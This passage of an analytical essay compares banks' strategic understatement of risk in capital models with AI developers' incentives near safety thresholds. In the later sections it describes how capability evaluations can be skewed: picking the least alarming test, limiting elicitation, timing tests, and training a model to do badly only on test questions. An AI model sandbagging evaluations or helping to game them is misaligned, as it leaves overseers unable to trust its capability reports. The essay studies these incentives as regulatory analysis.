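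Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks lending to the same company in the same year, where one bank's loan was already under an internal model and the other's was still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because loan contracts generally put a company in default on all its loans if it defaults on one, and collateral enters the capital formula separately. The comparison also controlled for general differences between the banks in each year.

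Banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they affected required capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that, at the median PD, correcting this would raise required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent, from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09 for every €100 of unsecured lending.

The averages for 2008 to 2012 point the same way.

| | Loans under internal models | Loans awaiting approval |
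|---|---|---|
| Reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Initial loss rate | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In each of the five years, the PDs that set capital were lower than the actual default rate. The PDs that didn't set capital roughly matched that rate in 2008 and were too high afterwards, as one would expect during a recovery from estimates based on past data.

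The interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew their reported PDs were too low. Even for the same company in the same period, banks charged more on the loans under internal models, although they reported lower PDs for them. A lender that believed its own PDs would normally charge less when the PD was lower. But the German credit register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayment schedules and company accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 of nearly 300,000 yearly observations.

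### The €34.7 billion gap

Behn and colleagues also recalculated the capital requirements using actual default rates instead of the reported PDs. They sorted the loans under internal models into four equal groups by reported PD.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 at reported PDs | Capital per €100 at actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
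| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital on the unsecured part of these loans, or 76 per cent more than they had to hold. The group with the lowest PDs accounts for €24.4 billion of this.

The €34.7 billion includes the effect of every reason the PDs were too low, not only deliberate shading. Sorting loans by their reported PD also exaggerates the gap at the bottom, because even an honest bank's lowest estimates will include many that are low by mistake. But such mistakes would also make the highest estimates too high, and in the German data those were too low as well. The comparison within the same company and year, where the gap was 22 to 29 per cent, is a better measure of the incentive's effect.

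The gap also varied with the incentive. It was wider for companies with low PDs, where the formula is steepest. For the same company in the same year, banks reported lower PDs if they had less capital or depended more on lending for their income. The underestimation disappeared among loans from banks with capital ratios above 16.7 per cent. The results were weaker for the very few companies with an external credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating.

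Banks understated risk on new loans. They underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than on loans made in the year before it. Loans in portfolios still awaiting approval to switch showed no such difference. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the PDs of existing borrowers when a portfolio switched, and they point out that supervisors would have noticed a cut.

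A bank couldn't alter an approved model without permission, but it could influence the model's inputs. Some models use judgements about a company's management or competitive position, and a loan officer can leave bad news out of those judgements. This may happen without anyone ordering it. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud.

### Other explanations for the German results

Behn and colleagues consider several other explanations, including that banks switched their most optimistic models first. But supervisors approved models with good data first, and these separated defaulters from non-defaulters better than the others did. Switching optimistic models early also wouldn't explain why the bias was worse in new loans.

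Another possibility is a winner's curse. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 per cent. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and makes the loan, so the register records 0.8 per cent even though no bank deliberately understated the risk. Lower capital charges for safe borrowers would make this more common, because banks would compete hardest for the companies whose risk their own models underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that some of this may have happened. But it doesn't explain the higher interest rates or why banks short of capital reported lower PDs.

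Banks that estimated more of the inputs themselves, under the advanced version of the rules, had lower risk weights and higher losses, although there was too little data to confirm this in the most demanding statistical tests. This suggests that rigid rules were not to blame. If the problem had arisen because supervisors made banks keep using outdated approved models while loan officers could still adjust interest rates, banks with more discretion should have done better.

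The loans under internal models defaulted more often in both the downturn and the recovery, which suggests that their higher interest rates were not just compensation for a tendency to default together in recessions. Later speeches by senior central bankers suggest that they did not welcome the shading, although supervisors may have noticed it and tolerated it to encourage lending.

The evidence best fits banks understating risk deliberately or out of habit. The motive makes no difference to their ability to absorb losses. Behn and colleagues leave open whether the reform did more harm than good. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others, and some of those loans were presumably worth making.

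### Trading losses and shared loans

A trading desk can check its value at risk the next day, whereas a PD takes at least a year to check. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts how often 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe lost more in a day than the value at risk they had reported. An accurate model would produce about 0.63 of these exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. The value at risk they reported was therefore much too high in quiet years and much too low in the crisis.

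Market turmoil explains part of this, but banks with less equity had more exceptions than others in the same quarter. When a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Riskier trading alone shouldn't have this effect, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in a hundred. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank understated its value at risk by about 20 per cent if its equity was one standard deviation below that of a truthful bank.

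The link was strongest just after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, when the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Banks most needed to save capital at the time when supervisors most needed accurate figures. Some banks may have been less prepared for the crisis, so that their capital and their models failed together, and this is hard to rule out completely with only 16 banks.

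Banks can legitimately make many choices that affect the result, such as how many years of market data to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, collected data on these choices and found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible by itself, which makes this kind of understatement hard to punish.

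American data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, allow an even closer comparison than the German data. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the PDs that 15 banks reported for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. Low-capital banks reported PDs up to 1 percentage point lower than high-capital banks did, enough to change the risk-weighted assets on a typical loan by 33 per cent.

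Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, because a bank that is relaxed about risk might both hold little capital and sincerely believe its low PDs. The link between low capital and low PDs remained. Low-capital banks' PDs also explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks left out information they used to set rates. The effect was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. This evidence is limited because some of the banks were still in a trial period, when low PDs did not yet reduce their required capital, though they may have wanted to establish low estimates before the rules took effect.

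The American study found more shading for risky borrowers, while the German one found the most for safe borrowers. Both papers explain their result by the shape of the Basel curve. In the German paper, Behn and colleagues argue that a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. In the American one, Plosser and Santos argue that a bank must cut a high PD further to save the same amount. The formula m = a / k fits the German result only if shading by a given number of points is equally risky for the bank at every PD, but half a point is much easier to hide in a PD of 10 per cent than in one of 0.6 per cent.

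The evidence for shading is that the differences between banks' PDs follow the banks' need for capital. The differences alone would not prove it. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, finds that banks in a syndicate also disagree because they use different credit models, and the quality of their private information may differ too.

### The London Whale

By January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Bruno Iksil, the trader behind them, became known as the London Whale. The case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* describes how the office exceeded its limit on value at risk for four days in a row, then switched to a new model on 30 January. The measured value at risk immediately fell by about half.

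A US Senate subcommittee investigated and described the new model as "hurriedly adopted" while the office was in breach of its limit (quoted in Common Dreams, *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying Scheming Rogue Trader Quelle Surprise*, 2013). Analysts had concluded that the old model overstated the risk. The subcommittee also found that managers largely ignored breaches of the portfolio's limits or ended them by raising the limit.

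The new model also had an error in a spreadsheet formula that lowered the value at risk, JPMorgan's own inquiry found (*Spreadsheet Snags*, Treasury & Risk, 2013). A risk committee had approved the model, but an internal review found the calculations "error prone", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The bank returned to the old model when it discovered the problem. It lost about $6 billion on the portfolio.

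The office had two reasons to want a lower risk figure. The immediate one was an internal limit, which is a threshold rather than a continuous charge. But *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* also describes a failed attempt to reduce the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, and treats capital as central to the changes in the office's models. One episode can't show how much of the fall in measured risk came from these incentives and how much from carelessness. The incentives can also make carelessness worse, since people under pressure to lower a number are less likely to look for mistakes that lower it.

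### Why researchers could detect the shading

A supervisor needs data on many loans to show that a PD is too low. Suppose a bank has 500 loans with a true PD of 1.00 per cent and reports 0.75 per cent. It should expect five defaults in a year, while its reported PD implies 3.75. Even if the reported PD were right, the bank would have about a one-in-three chance of five or more defaults, so five defaults would not show that the PD was too low. The supervisor would need about 8,000 such loans to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the understatement with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and more if defaults cluster in bad years.

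Behn and colleagues had the whole German credit register, which covers loans of €1.5 million or more. The supervisors who approved the models had a harder job because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, each based on far fewer loans, and did not see the interest rates.

Comparing estimates from banks that lend to the same company is quicker, because the supervisor doesn't have to wait for defaults. If four banks put a borrower's PD at about 1 per cent and a fifth puts it at 0.6 per cent, the supervisor can ask the fifth to explain the difference. Peer comparison can't reveal a bias that all the banks share, but counting defaults eventually will. AI evaluators have much less evidence, because a developer tests only a few models a year and the catastrophes that evaluators worry about have not happened.

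### Floors and penalties

Regulators have responded partly by limiting what a bank can gain from a low estimate. The current minimum PD of 0.05 per cent would have done little about the German problem, because banks reported an average of 0.06 per cent for the loans with the lowest PDs, while the actual default rate was 0.53 per cent. The output floor is more effective. Under it, a bank with only such loans would need €5.80 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending instead of €1.90, close to the €6.10 that the actual defaults implied. But a bank whose total is above the floor can still reduce its capital requirement by shading its estimates.

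The backtesting penalty for trading models instead raises a bank's capital charge later if it reports too little risk now. Begley and colleagues report that, during the years they studied, banks multiplied their value at risk by 3 if they had up to four exceptions in a year. The multiplier rose to 3.4 at five exceptions, 3.75 at eight, 3.85 at nine and 4 at ten or more.

Suppose an honest bank has a value at risk of €100 million and a charge of €300 million. A bank with the same risk that understates its value at risk by 20 per cent starts with a charge of €240 million. Five exceptions raise this to €272 million, which is still less than the honest bank's charge. The two charges are equal at eight exceptions, and the second bank's charge is higher only from the ninth. If daily results follow a bell curve, the second bank should expect nearly eight exceptions a year.

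The penalty therefore roughly cancels the bank's saving, but only after the exceptions have built up. A bank that is desperate for capital today may accept that because it expects to raise capital more easily next year. Extra questions from its supervisor may deter it more than the multiplier does, but this effect weakens once the bank has entered the penalty zone. Begley and colleagues found that banks already heading for that zone averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks on course to stay out of it. They had only 24 observations of banks heading for the zone, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

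Supervisors still use the penalty. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR* reports that JPMorgan had to hold billions more in capital after the market turbulence that followed the American tariffs of April 2025. A sudden shock like that can produce exceptions at an honest bank too. Plosser and Santos note that the rules for credit models specified no comparable penalty for poor performance.

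### Closer monitoring

The European Central Bank chose closer inspection, and in 2017 it began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. In the simple model of shading, better inspection raises k, so banks shade less. But Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) argue in *Regulating a Model* that closer inspection may also lead a bank to stop looking for information that its regulator could use against it.

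In their example, a bank owes $1 and can invest $1 in a risky project. There are four equally likely situations. If the project fails, the bank's lenders bear some of the loss, so its shareholders sometimes want to invest when society would prefer that they didn't.

| Situation | Chance of success | Net gain to society | Net gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| B | 40% | −0.20 | 0.22 |
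| C | 40% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| D | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation exactly, or a rough one that only distinguishes A from the rest. Suppose the regulator sees everything the bank produces. With the detailed model, the regulator would allow the project only in D, and shareholders would gain 0.15 on average. With the rough model, the regulator would allow it in B, C and D, because the project is worthwhile on average across those three, and shareholders would gain 0.185. The bank therefore builds the rough model, and society gains 0.05.

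Now suppose the bank can keep the detailed model to itself. The bank shows the regulator the rough one and gets the same permission, but uses the detailed one to avoid investing in C. Society's gain doubles to 0.10. But if the bank owes only $0.80, its shareholders prefer the detailed model even when the regulator sees it. Full monitoring is then best, and society gains 0.15.

Leitner and Yilmaz conclude that full monitoring is best when a bank gains a lot from having good information, because it will gather the information anyway. Full monitoring is also best when the bank gains very little, because the regulator would have to give up almost all monitoring to get the bank to investigate, and would then learn almost nothing. Between these extremes, monitoring less can help. Their regulator permits or forbids an investment rather than setting a capital charge, so their numbers don't apply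 directly here. But a bank whose PDs set its capital has a similar reason not to record a loan officer's doubts about a borrower.

### The American retreat from internal models

In March 2026, US regulators proposed ending the advanced approaches, the rules under which the largest banks use their own credit models to calculate their capital requirements. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, these banks currently calculate their requirements twice, once with their own models and once with the standardised approach, and must meet the stricter result. The proposal would replace both calculations with one based on standardised requirements, called the Expanded Risk-Based Approach.

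If a bank's own PD no longer affects its capital requirement, a is zero and the bank has no capital incentive to understate the PD. The change would weaken that incentive less in the United States than it would have in Germany, because a bank whose standardised requirement was already stricter than its model-based one gained nothing from a lower PD.

Standardised rules bring back some of the problems that internal models were meant to solve, because a bank can earn higher interest by lending to the riskier borrowers within a category without needing more capital. A bank that does this has too little capital for its risks, even though it misreports nothing. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would prevent this, because banks would adapt their lending to whatever the models measured badly. Giving up internal models also doesn't necessarily raise capital requirements.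 The agencies estimate that their proposals would reduce the common equity required of the largest banks by up to 4.8 per cent.

The rules were not final at the start of December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December that the Board expected to finalise them shortly, but she gave no date.

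## How firms behave near a threshold

Under a continuous capital charge, every bank gains by slightly understating its risk. Under a deployment gate, most firms gain nothing from a slightly lower estimate, because they would still be on the same side of the threshold. But a firm just above the threshold can avoid the whole cost of the obligation with a small understatement.

### Shading to get under a threshold

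Suppose a firm must pay an extra J if it reports a risk above the threshold. As in the earlier model of bank shading, understating the risk by m costs the firm k × m² / 2. A firm whose true risk is d above the threshold can report the truth and pay J, or report a value just under the threshold at a cost of k × d² / 2. Going any lower would cost more and save nothing. The firm therefore misreports if k × d² / 2 is less than J, or equivalently if d is less than √(2J / k).

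With J = 9 and k = 2, this window is 3 units wide. If the threshold is 50, a firm with a true risk of 52 spends 4 to save 9, and reports just under 50. A firm at 54 would have to spend 16, so it reports truthfully. Firms already below 50 have no reason to misreport. As a result, there are too many reports just under 50 and none between 50 and 53.

Better inspection narrows the window only slowly. If the regulator makes shading four times as costly, so that k rises from 2 to 8, the window halves to 1.5. Under a continuous charge, the same increase would cut each firm's shading to a quarter of its previous level. The window also grows only with the square root of the gate's value to firms, which helps the regulator, because a gate worth four times as much has a window only twice as wide.

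If all firms had the same k, the regulator could correct for the shading by lowering the threshold to 47. Firms with true risks between 47 and 50 would misreport and escape the obligation, which is meant only for firms above 50. Firms above 50 would lose more than they gained by doing the same. But a firm with a k of 0.5 has a window of 6, so it could still report a risk below 47 when its true risk was almost 53.

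### Smaller steps and slopes

The regulator could also divide the step of 9 into five steps of 1.8, spaced 1.8 units of risk apart, or replace it with a charge that rises by 1 per unit of risk over 9 units. Under all these rules, the charge is 9 higher for the riskiest firms than for the safest. The table compares the rules for k = 2, with firms evenly spread at an average of one per unit of risk.

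| Rule | Number of firms that shade | Largest understatement | Total understatement | Total cost of shading to firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Five steps of 1.8 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Slope of 1 over a range of 9 | 9.25 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The total understatement is J / k, or 4.5, in every case. This is because a slightly riskier firm can always send the same report as its neighbour by shading a little more, which costs it k × m per unit of extra shading. A firm's combined cost, from the obligation and the shading, therefore rises by k × m for each unit of true risk. That cost is 0 for firms well below the range of the rule and 9 for firms well above it, so the increases in between must add up to 9 and the understatements must add up to 9 / k.

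Dividing the step spreads the same total amount of shading over more firms, so no single report is as far from the truth. Firms also spend less on finding and defending favourable methods. Under the slope, nearly all the reports stay in the right order, so a regulator who knows roughly how much firms shade can add it back. The regulator can't do this under the single step, where firms with true risks of 50 and 53 send the same report.

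The equal totals depend on firms being evenly spread. If ten firms all have true risks 2 units above the threshold, the single step produces a total understatement of 20, while a slope that covers all ten produces 5. If all ten are 5 units above, the step produces none and the slope still produces 5. Competing AI developers tend to release models of similar ability at about the same time, so a gate may affect none of them one year and several the next. The calculation also assumes that a firm knows its true risk and can choose its report precisely, but a developer that isn't sure what its tests will show can't aim for a report of 49.

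The total understatement also depends on what shading costs the firm. Even a small lie can carry a fixed cost, because an employee may report it or a court may punish it. Choosing the lower of two respectable estimates costs nothing, because no one could object to it. The next table gives the total understatement when any shading costs an extra 1, and when the first 0.25 units are free.

| Assumption | One step | Five steps | Slope |
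|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost of shading | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fixed cost of 1 for any shading | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| First 0.25 units free | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

If understating risk has a fixed cost of 1, no firm on the slope does it, because it could gain at most 0.25. If small understatements are free, every firm on the slope makes one, and the total understatement is larger than under the single step. The largest understatement by any one firm is still smaller under the slope, at 0.75 units compared with 3.25 under the step.

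AI evaluation probably has elements of both. An executive who tells staff to hide a result takes a serious risk, but honest experts can disagree widely about what a model can do, so a firm may have a lot of room to shade its results without much risk. In that case, a graduated rule would lead to more shading overall but fewer extreme cases.

### Coarse credit ratings

Credit rating agencies use a few grades to describe companies whose chances of default lie on a continuous scale. Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, explain this as a way of limiting ratings inflation. In their model, an agency cares partly about the companies it rates, which want high ratings, and partly about investors, who want accurate ones. It wants to inflate its ratings, but prefers an unbiased rating to one inflated beyond a certain point.

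A simplified example shows how coarse grades can help. Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the agency wants investors to think each company is 5 points better than it is. On a fine scale, the agency adds 5 points to every rating. Investors realise this and subtract 5, so the agency adds 10, and soon investors learn very little from the ratings.

Now suppose there are only two grades, with the boundary at 40. Investors take the lower grade to mean a quality of about 20 and the higher one to mean about 70. If a company's true quality is 35, the agency wants investors to believe it is 40, a small exaggeration. The lower grade falls 20 points short of that and the higher one overshoots it by 30, so the agency gives the lower grade, which is the honest one.

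The firm in the step model behaves differently because it always wants the lower obligation, however misleading its report. That seems a fair description of a bank short of capital, but the people who evaluate AI models may be more like the rating agency. A member of a developer's safety staff might report 48 when the best estimate is 51, but refuse to call a model harmless while believing it could help someone make a weapon. Broad categories would help keep such a person honest, provided they think about what the category will lead others to believe. If they think only about the score, moving a model from 51 to 49 will still look like a small exaggeration.

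Coarse ratings also lose information. Goel and Thakor try to explain why agencies use coarse ratings even when they reduce welfare, and find that competition between agencies can make ratings even coarser. In the later paper *Can information imprecision be valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor use a model to show that coarse ratings may sometimes be best for welfare, although the agencies choose them to maximise profit. Neither model includes a rule that attaches a fixed obligation to each grade.

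### The surcharge on the largest banks

American banks have been responding to a stepped capital rule for about a decade. The Federal Reserve requires extra capital from eight banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. One method scores each bank on its size, links with other financial firms, complexity, business abroad and use of short-term wholesale funding, meaning borrowing that large lenders can quickly withdraw. A second method leaves out the funding measure and considers how easily other firms could replace the bank's services. The bank must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges, and the method with the funding measure gives surcharges about twice as high on average.

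Under that method, the surcharge rises by 0.5 percentage points for every 100 points of score. The Board chose wide bands in 2015 so that a modest change in a bank's business would not usually change its surcharge. But the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal from March 2026, reports that scores "tend to cluster close to the upper limit" of a band, especially at the end of the year.

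For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, moving up a band requires $5 billion more capital. The Board proposes 20-point bands with steps of 0.1 percentage points, so the same bank would need only $1 billion more at each boundary. The table shows how changing only the bands would affect this bank.

| Score | Surcharge now | Proposed surcharge | Capital now | Proposed capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
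| 530 | 3.0% | 2.8% | $30bn | $28bn |
| 580 | 3.0% | 3.0% | $30bn | $30bn |
| 629 | 3.0% | 3.2% | $30bn | $32bn |
| 630 | 3.5% | 3.3% | $35bn | $33bn |

Under the new rule, a bank that has kept its score at 629 would lose much of its reward for doing so. In the step model, a step one-fifth as large has a window about 45 per cent as wide. If a bank now finds it worthwhile to cut its score by up to 30 points to stay in a lower band, it would then cut by up to about 13. Although the cuts would be much smaller, more banks would have some reason to make them in any given year, because 13 points is most of a 20-point band, while 30 is less than a third of a 100-point one.

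Not all of this clustering is misreporting. A bank that stops growing because it has reached a score of 629 has limited its importance to the financial system, which is what the surcharge should encourage. The pattern at year-end is more worrying because most parts of the score depend on a bank's position on 31 December, so a bank can reduce its surcharge by shrinking for a few days and then growing again. This practice, known as window dressing, produces a report that is accurate for that date but misleading about the rest of the year.

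The Federal Reserve cites several studies that found some large banks, in the United States and elsewhere, reporting lower amounts at year-end than at other times. In one of these, a 2020 study, Federal Reserve economists Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende found that American banks subject to the surcharge reduced the face value of their privately traded derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did. Comparing the two groups helps separate the surcharge's effect from ordinary reasons all banks may have to do less business in late December. These reductions can disrupt markets in which other firms need to borrow or trade.

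To remedy this, the Board would have banks report daily averages for items that are easy to change at short notice, such as derivatives and securities held for trading, and monthly averages for others. Suppose a bank has derivatives with a face value of $50 trillion for most of the year and cuts them to $40 trillion for the last 15 days. The current rule counts $40 trillion. A daily average would count about $49.6 trillion, so the bank would get almost no benefit unless it stayed smaller for much longer.

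The Board estimates that averaging would raise the eight banks' scores by about 2 per cent on average, mostly through derivatives. On a score of 600 that is 12 points, which could move a bank near a boundary into a higher band but would not affect one in the middle of a wide band. The estimate comes from quarterly data, so it would miss any reductions that banks make at the end of every quarter.

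Averaging alone would stop a bank from avoiding a higher surcharge by shrinking in December, but crossing a boundary would still raise its capital requirement by $5 billion. Narrower bands would reduce that increase to $1 billion, but without averaging the bank could still avoid it by shrinking for a few days. One large step would also remain, because the surcharge starts at 1 per cent.

Although the proposal is a tightening in some respects, other changes in it would reduce the eight banks' scores by 22 per cent in aggregate, partly to correct for economic growth that had raised them. EconoTimes reports that the new surcharge was still not final at the start of December 2026, when Bowman testified to Congress about it and the Basel rules. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, adds that Bowman expected a vote on the Basel rules by the end of the year.

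Firms other than banks also bunch below thresholds. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data from 1995 to 2007 to show that far more French firms had 49 employees than 50. They estimated that the laws cost larger firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. A firm can stay at 49 by not hiring or by counting its staff favourably, so the bunching alone doesn't show how many firms misreported.

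### A developer's influence over its own gate

An AI developer can affect what happens at a gate in several ways, most of which don't require a false statement.

- It chooses the tests. Suppose three honest and independent tests of the same ability each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the three results will be about 4 points below the truth on average. A developer that relies on whichever test looks least alarming therefore shades by 4 points without altering a single result.
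- It decides how hard to try to draw out the model's ability. If a model solves a task on 20 per cent of attempts and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89 per cent of the time. With an alarm set at 50 per cent, the number of attempts alone determines whether the alarm goes off.
- It chooses when to test. Staff can evaluate an early version of a model before later training improves it, or finish the work just before a launch, when a bad result would be most expensive.
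- It interprets the results, including what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice and whether a high score reflects real ability or a flaw in the test. Developers have good reason to look for flaws, but they may look harder when the score is too high than when it is comfortably low.
- It can rewrite the threshold, or the duties that follow from crossing it.

Banks have some of these options because they also choose data and methods, but for the most part only AI developers can rewrite the rule.

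This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. A team has more reason to check an alarming result than a reassuring one. If both kinds of result are right equally often, the extra checking will remove more of the false alarms than of the false reassurances. Some of Anthropic's early evaluations lacked basic techniques that could have raised the scores, but the company's review doesn't show that it left them out to keep the scores low.

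### Changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can compare many of the revisions with the company's explanations for them. The table leaves out the February 2026 rewrite.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Raised the interval between evaluations from three months to six | To avoid rushed elicitation of lower quality |
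| March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold into two levels | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must cover | A minor revision |
| April 2026 | Specified that a doubling of AI progress means progress in overall capabilities | To remove an ambiguity that readers had noticed |
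| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat of concern more closely |

The longer interval is plausibly justified because hurried testing tends to make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. But a longer interval also gives models more time to improve between evaluations. If their time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. The change may therefore have made each evaluation more accurate while making the policy slower to respond to those improvements.

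The same revision turned one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. In the step model, this change reduces J.

The change of May 2025 fits the incentive most closely. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic excluded from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign state. The revision excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. Later that month the company released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time, so it had narrowed the requirement just before having to meet it. Staff may also have discovered what was feasible only when they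 tried to implement the standard. The two explanations are compatible, and the timing fits both.

The April 2026 clarification affects how soon a model could cross the threshold. The old wording could have covered AI that doubled researchers' productivity, even if a shortage of computing power kept overall progress from doubling. Anthropic says it had always meant overall progress and that the policy's substance did not change significantly.

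Other revisions gave the company more obligations or less control. The March 2025 version added a new threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It has also given employees more ways to report that the company isn't following its policy. That should raise k, because shading is riskier when more people can expose it.

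### The difficulty of proving gaming

A log of changes helps outsiders assess a framework, but most developers disclose less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

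The vagueness of the frameworks makes this harder. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit, stated as a probability and a severity of harm, would help people see when a standard weakens. If a company raises its limit on the annual chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the change is obvious, but readers may not know whether replacing "severe" with "significant" weakens the standard. The study scores what companies have written, so a firm could do better or worse in practice than its score suggests.

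The statistical methods that reveal bunching elsewhere won't work here. If an honest developer's models are equally likely to fall just below or just above a threshold, the first five near it would all fall below by chance one time in 32. If a developer shaded its assessments more mildly, so that 70 per cent of these models fell below, a researcher would need about 37 of them for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. No developer has released nearly that many frontier models close to a single threshold. Pooling data from several companies would not help much, because each has its own thresholds and they keep changing.

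Bunching would also need careful interpretation. Models usually become more capable with each release, so an honest developer will often have a model just below the threshold before it has one above it. A developer might also remove dangerous biology from the training data to keep a model below the threshold. If that makes the model less useful to an attacker, the gate has worked as intended. But if the developer has trained the model to do badly only on the test questions, its score will be lower without the model being any less dangerous.

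The Federal Reserve could compare the same bank in December and in other months, and banks that pay the surcharge with banks that don't. The closest equivalent in AI would be for independent testers to evaluate the same version of a model as the developer, with the same access and tools. If the developer's results were regularly lower than the testers' for models near a threshold, and no different elsewhere, that would be evidence of shading even with a fairly small number of models. Until such data exist, a change in policy or a convenient result is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that a developer has gamed its gate.

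### Early declarations

Developers have sometimes done the opposite of what the step model predicts. Anthropic could have defended a more convenient finding for Claude Opus 4 than the one it chose, and so could OpenAI for Astra.

The simplest explanation within the model is that J was small. Anthropic found its ASL-3 safeguards affordable, and OpenAI already had stricter controls on Astra, so a finding of "not Critical" would have saved OpenAI little. With k = 2, the window is 1 unit when J is 1 and 3 units when J is 9.

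Wrongly ruling out a danger can also hurt a developer. If someone uses the model to cause harm that the developer had ruled out, the evaluation will be used as evidence against the developer in court and in the press. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk adds somewhat to the legal risk, though its good-faith exception limits how much.

An early declaration may even benefit a company by strengthening its reputation for caution, supporting its case for regulation, and leading customers to see the model as powerful. If these benefits are worth more to the company than the safeguards cost, J is negative and the company has a reason to overstate the danger. This doesn't mean that Anthropic or OpenAI did so, but it makes their early declarations weaker evidence of how they would behave if a declaration were costly.

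OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative in this respect, because delaying a finished model costs a company sales. But the decision followed a safety review rather than a finding about a capability threshold, so it is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to lose sales for the sake of caution than of how it assesses capability when a lot depends on the answer.

Firms are most likely to stop declaring early where the next set of safeguards is much more expensive than the last. Protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers may be impossible for now, so a rule requiring it before release would amount to a ban. If J rose from 1 to 36 with k still at 2, the window would grow from 1 unit to 6. Close competition would have a similar effect, because customers lost during a delay might not come back. Wider uncertainty about a model's abilities would too,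 because it makes a favourable reading easier to defend.

A developer in that position can also reduce J by changing its own rule. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, which dropped the general promise to pause, only two weeks after acknowledging that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed the old threshold for automated research. To cross the current threshold, a model must also do much more than an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic must still report on its models' risks, a duty attached to the old threshold, but it now has to do so whether or not a model has crossed any threshold.

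Rewriting the rule in public is better than skewing an assessment in private, because critics can read the new rule and object to it. A company that no longer has to stop when its model crosses a threshold also has less reason to deny that the model has crossed it. Weakening the commitment may therefore make the company's later assessments more honest.

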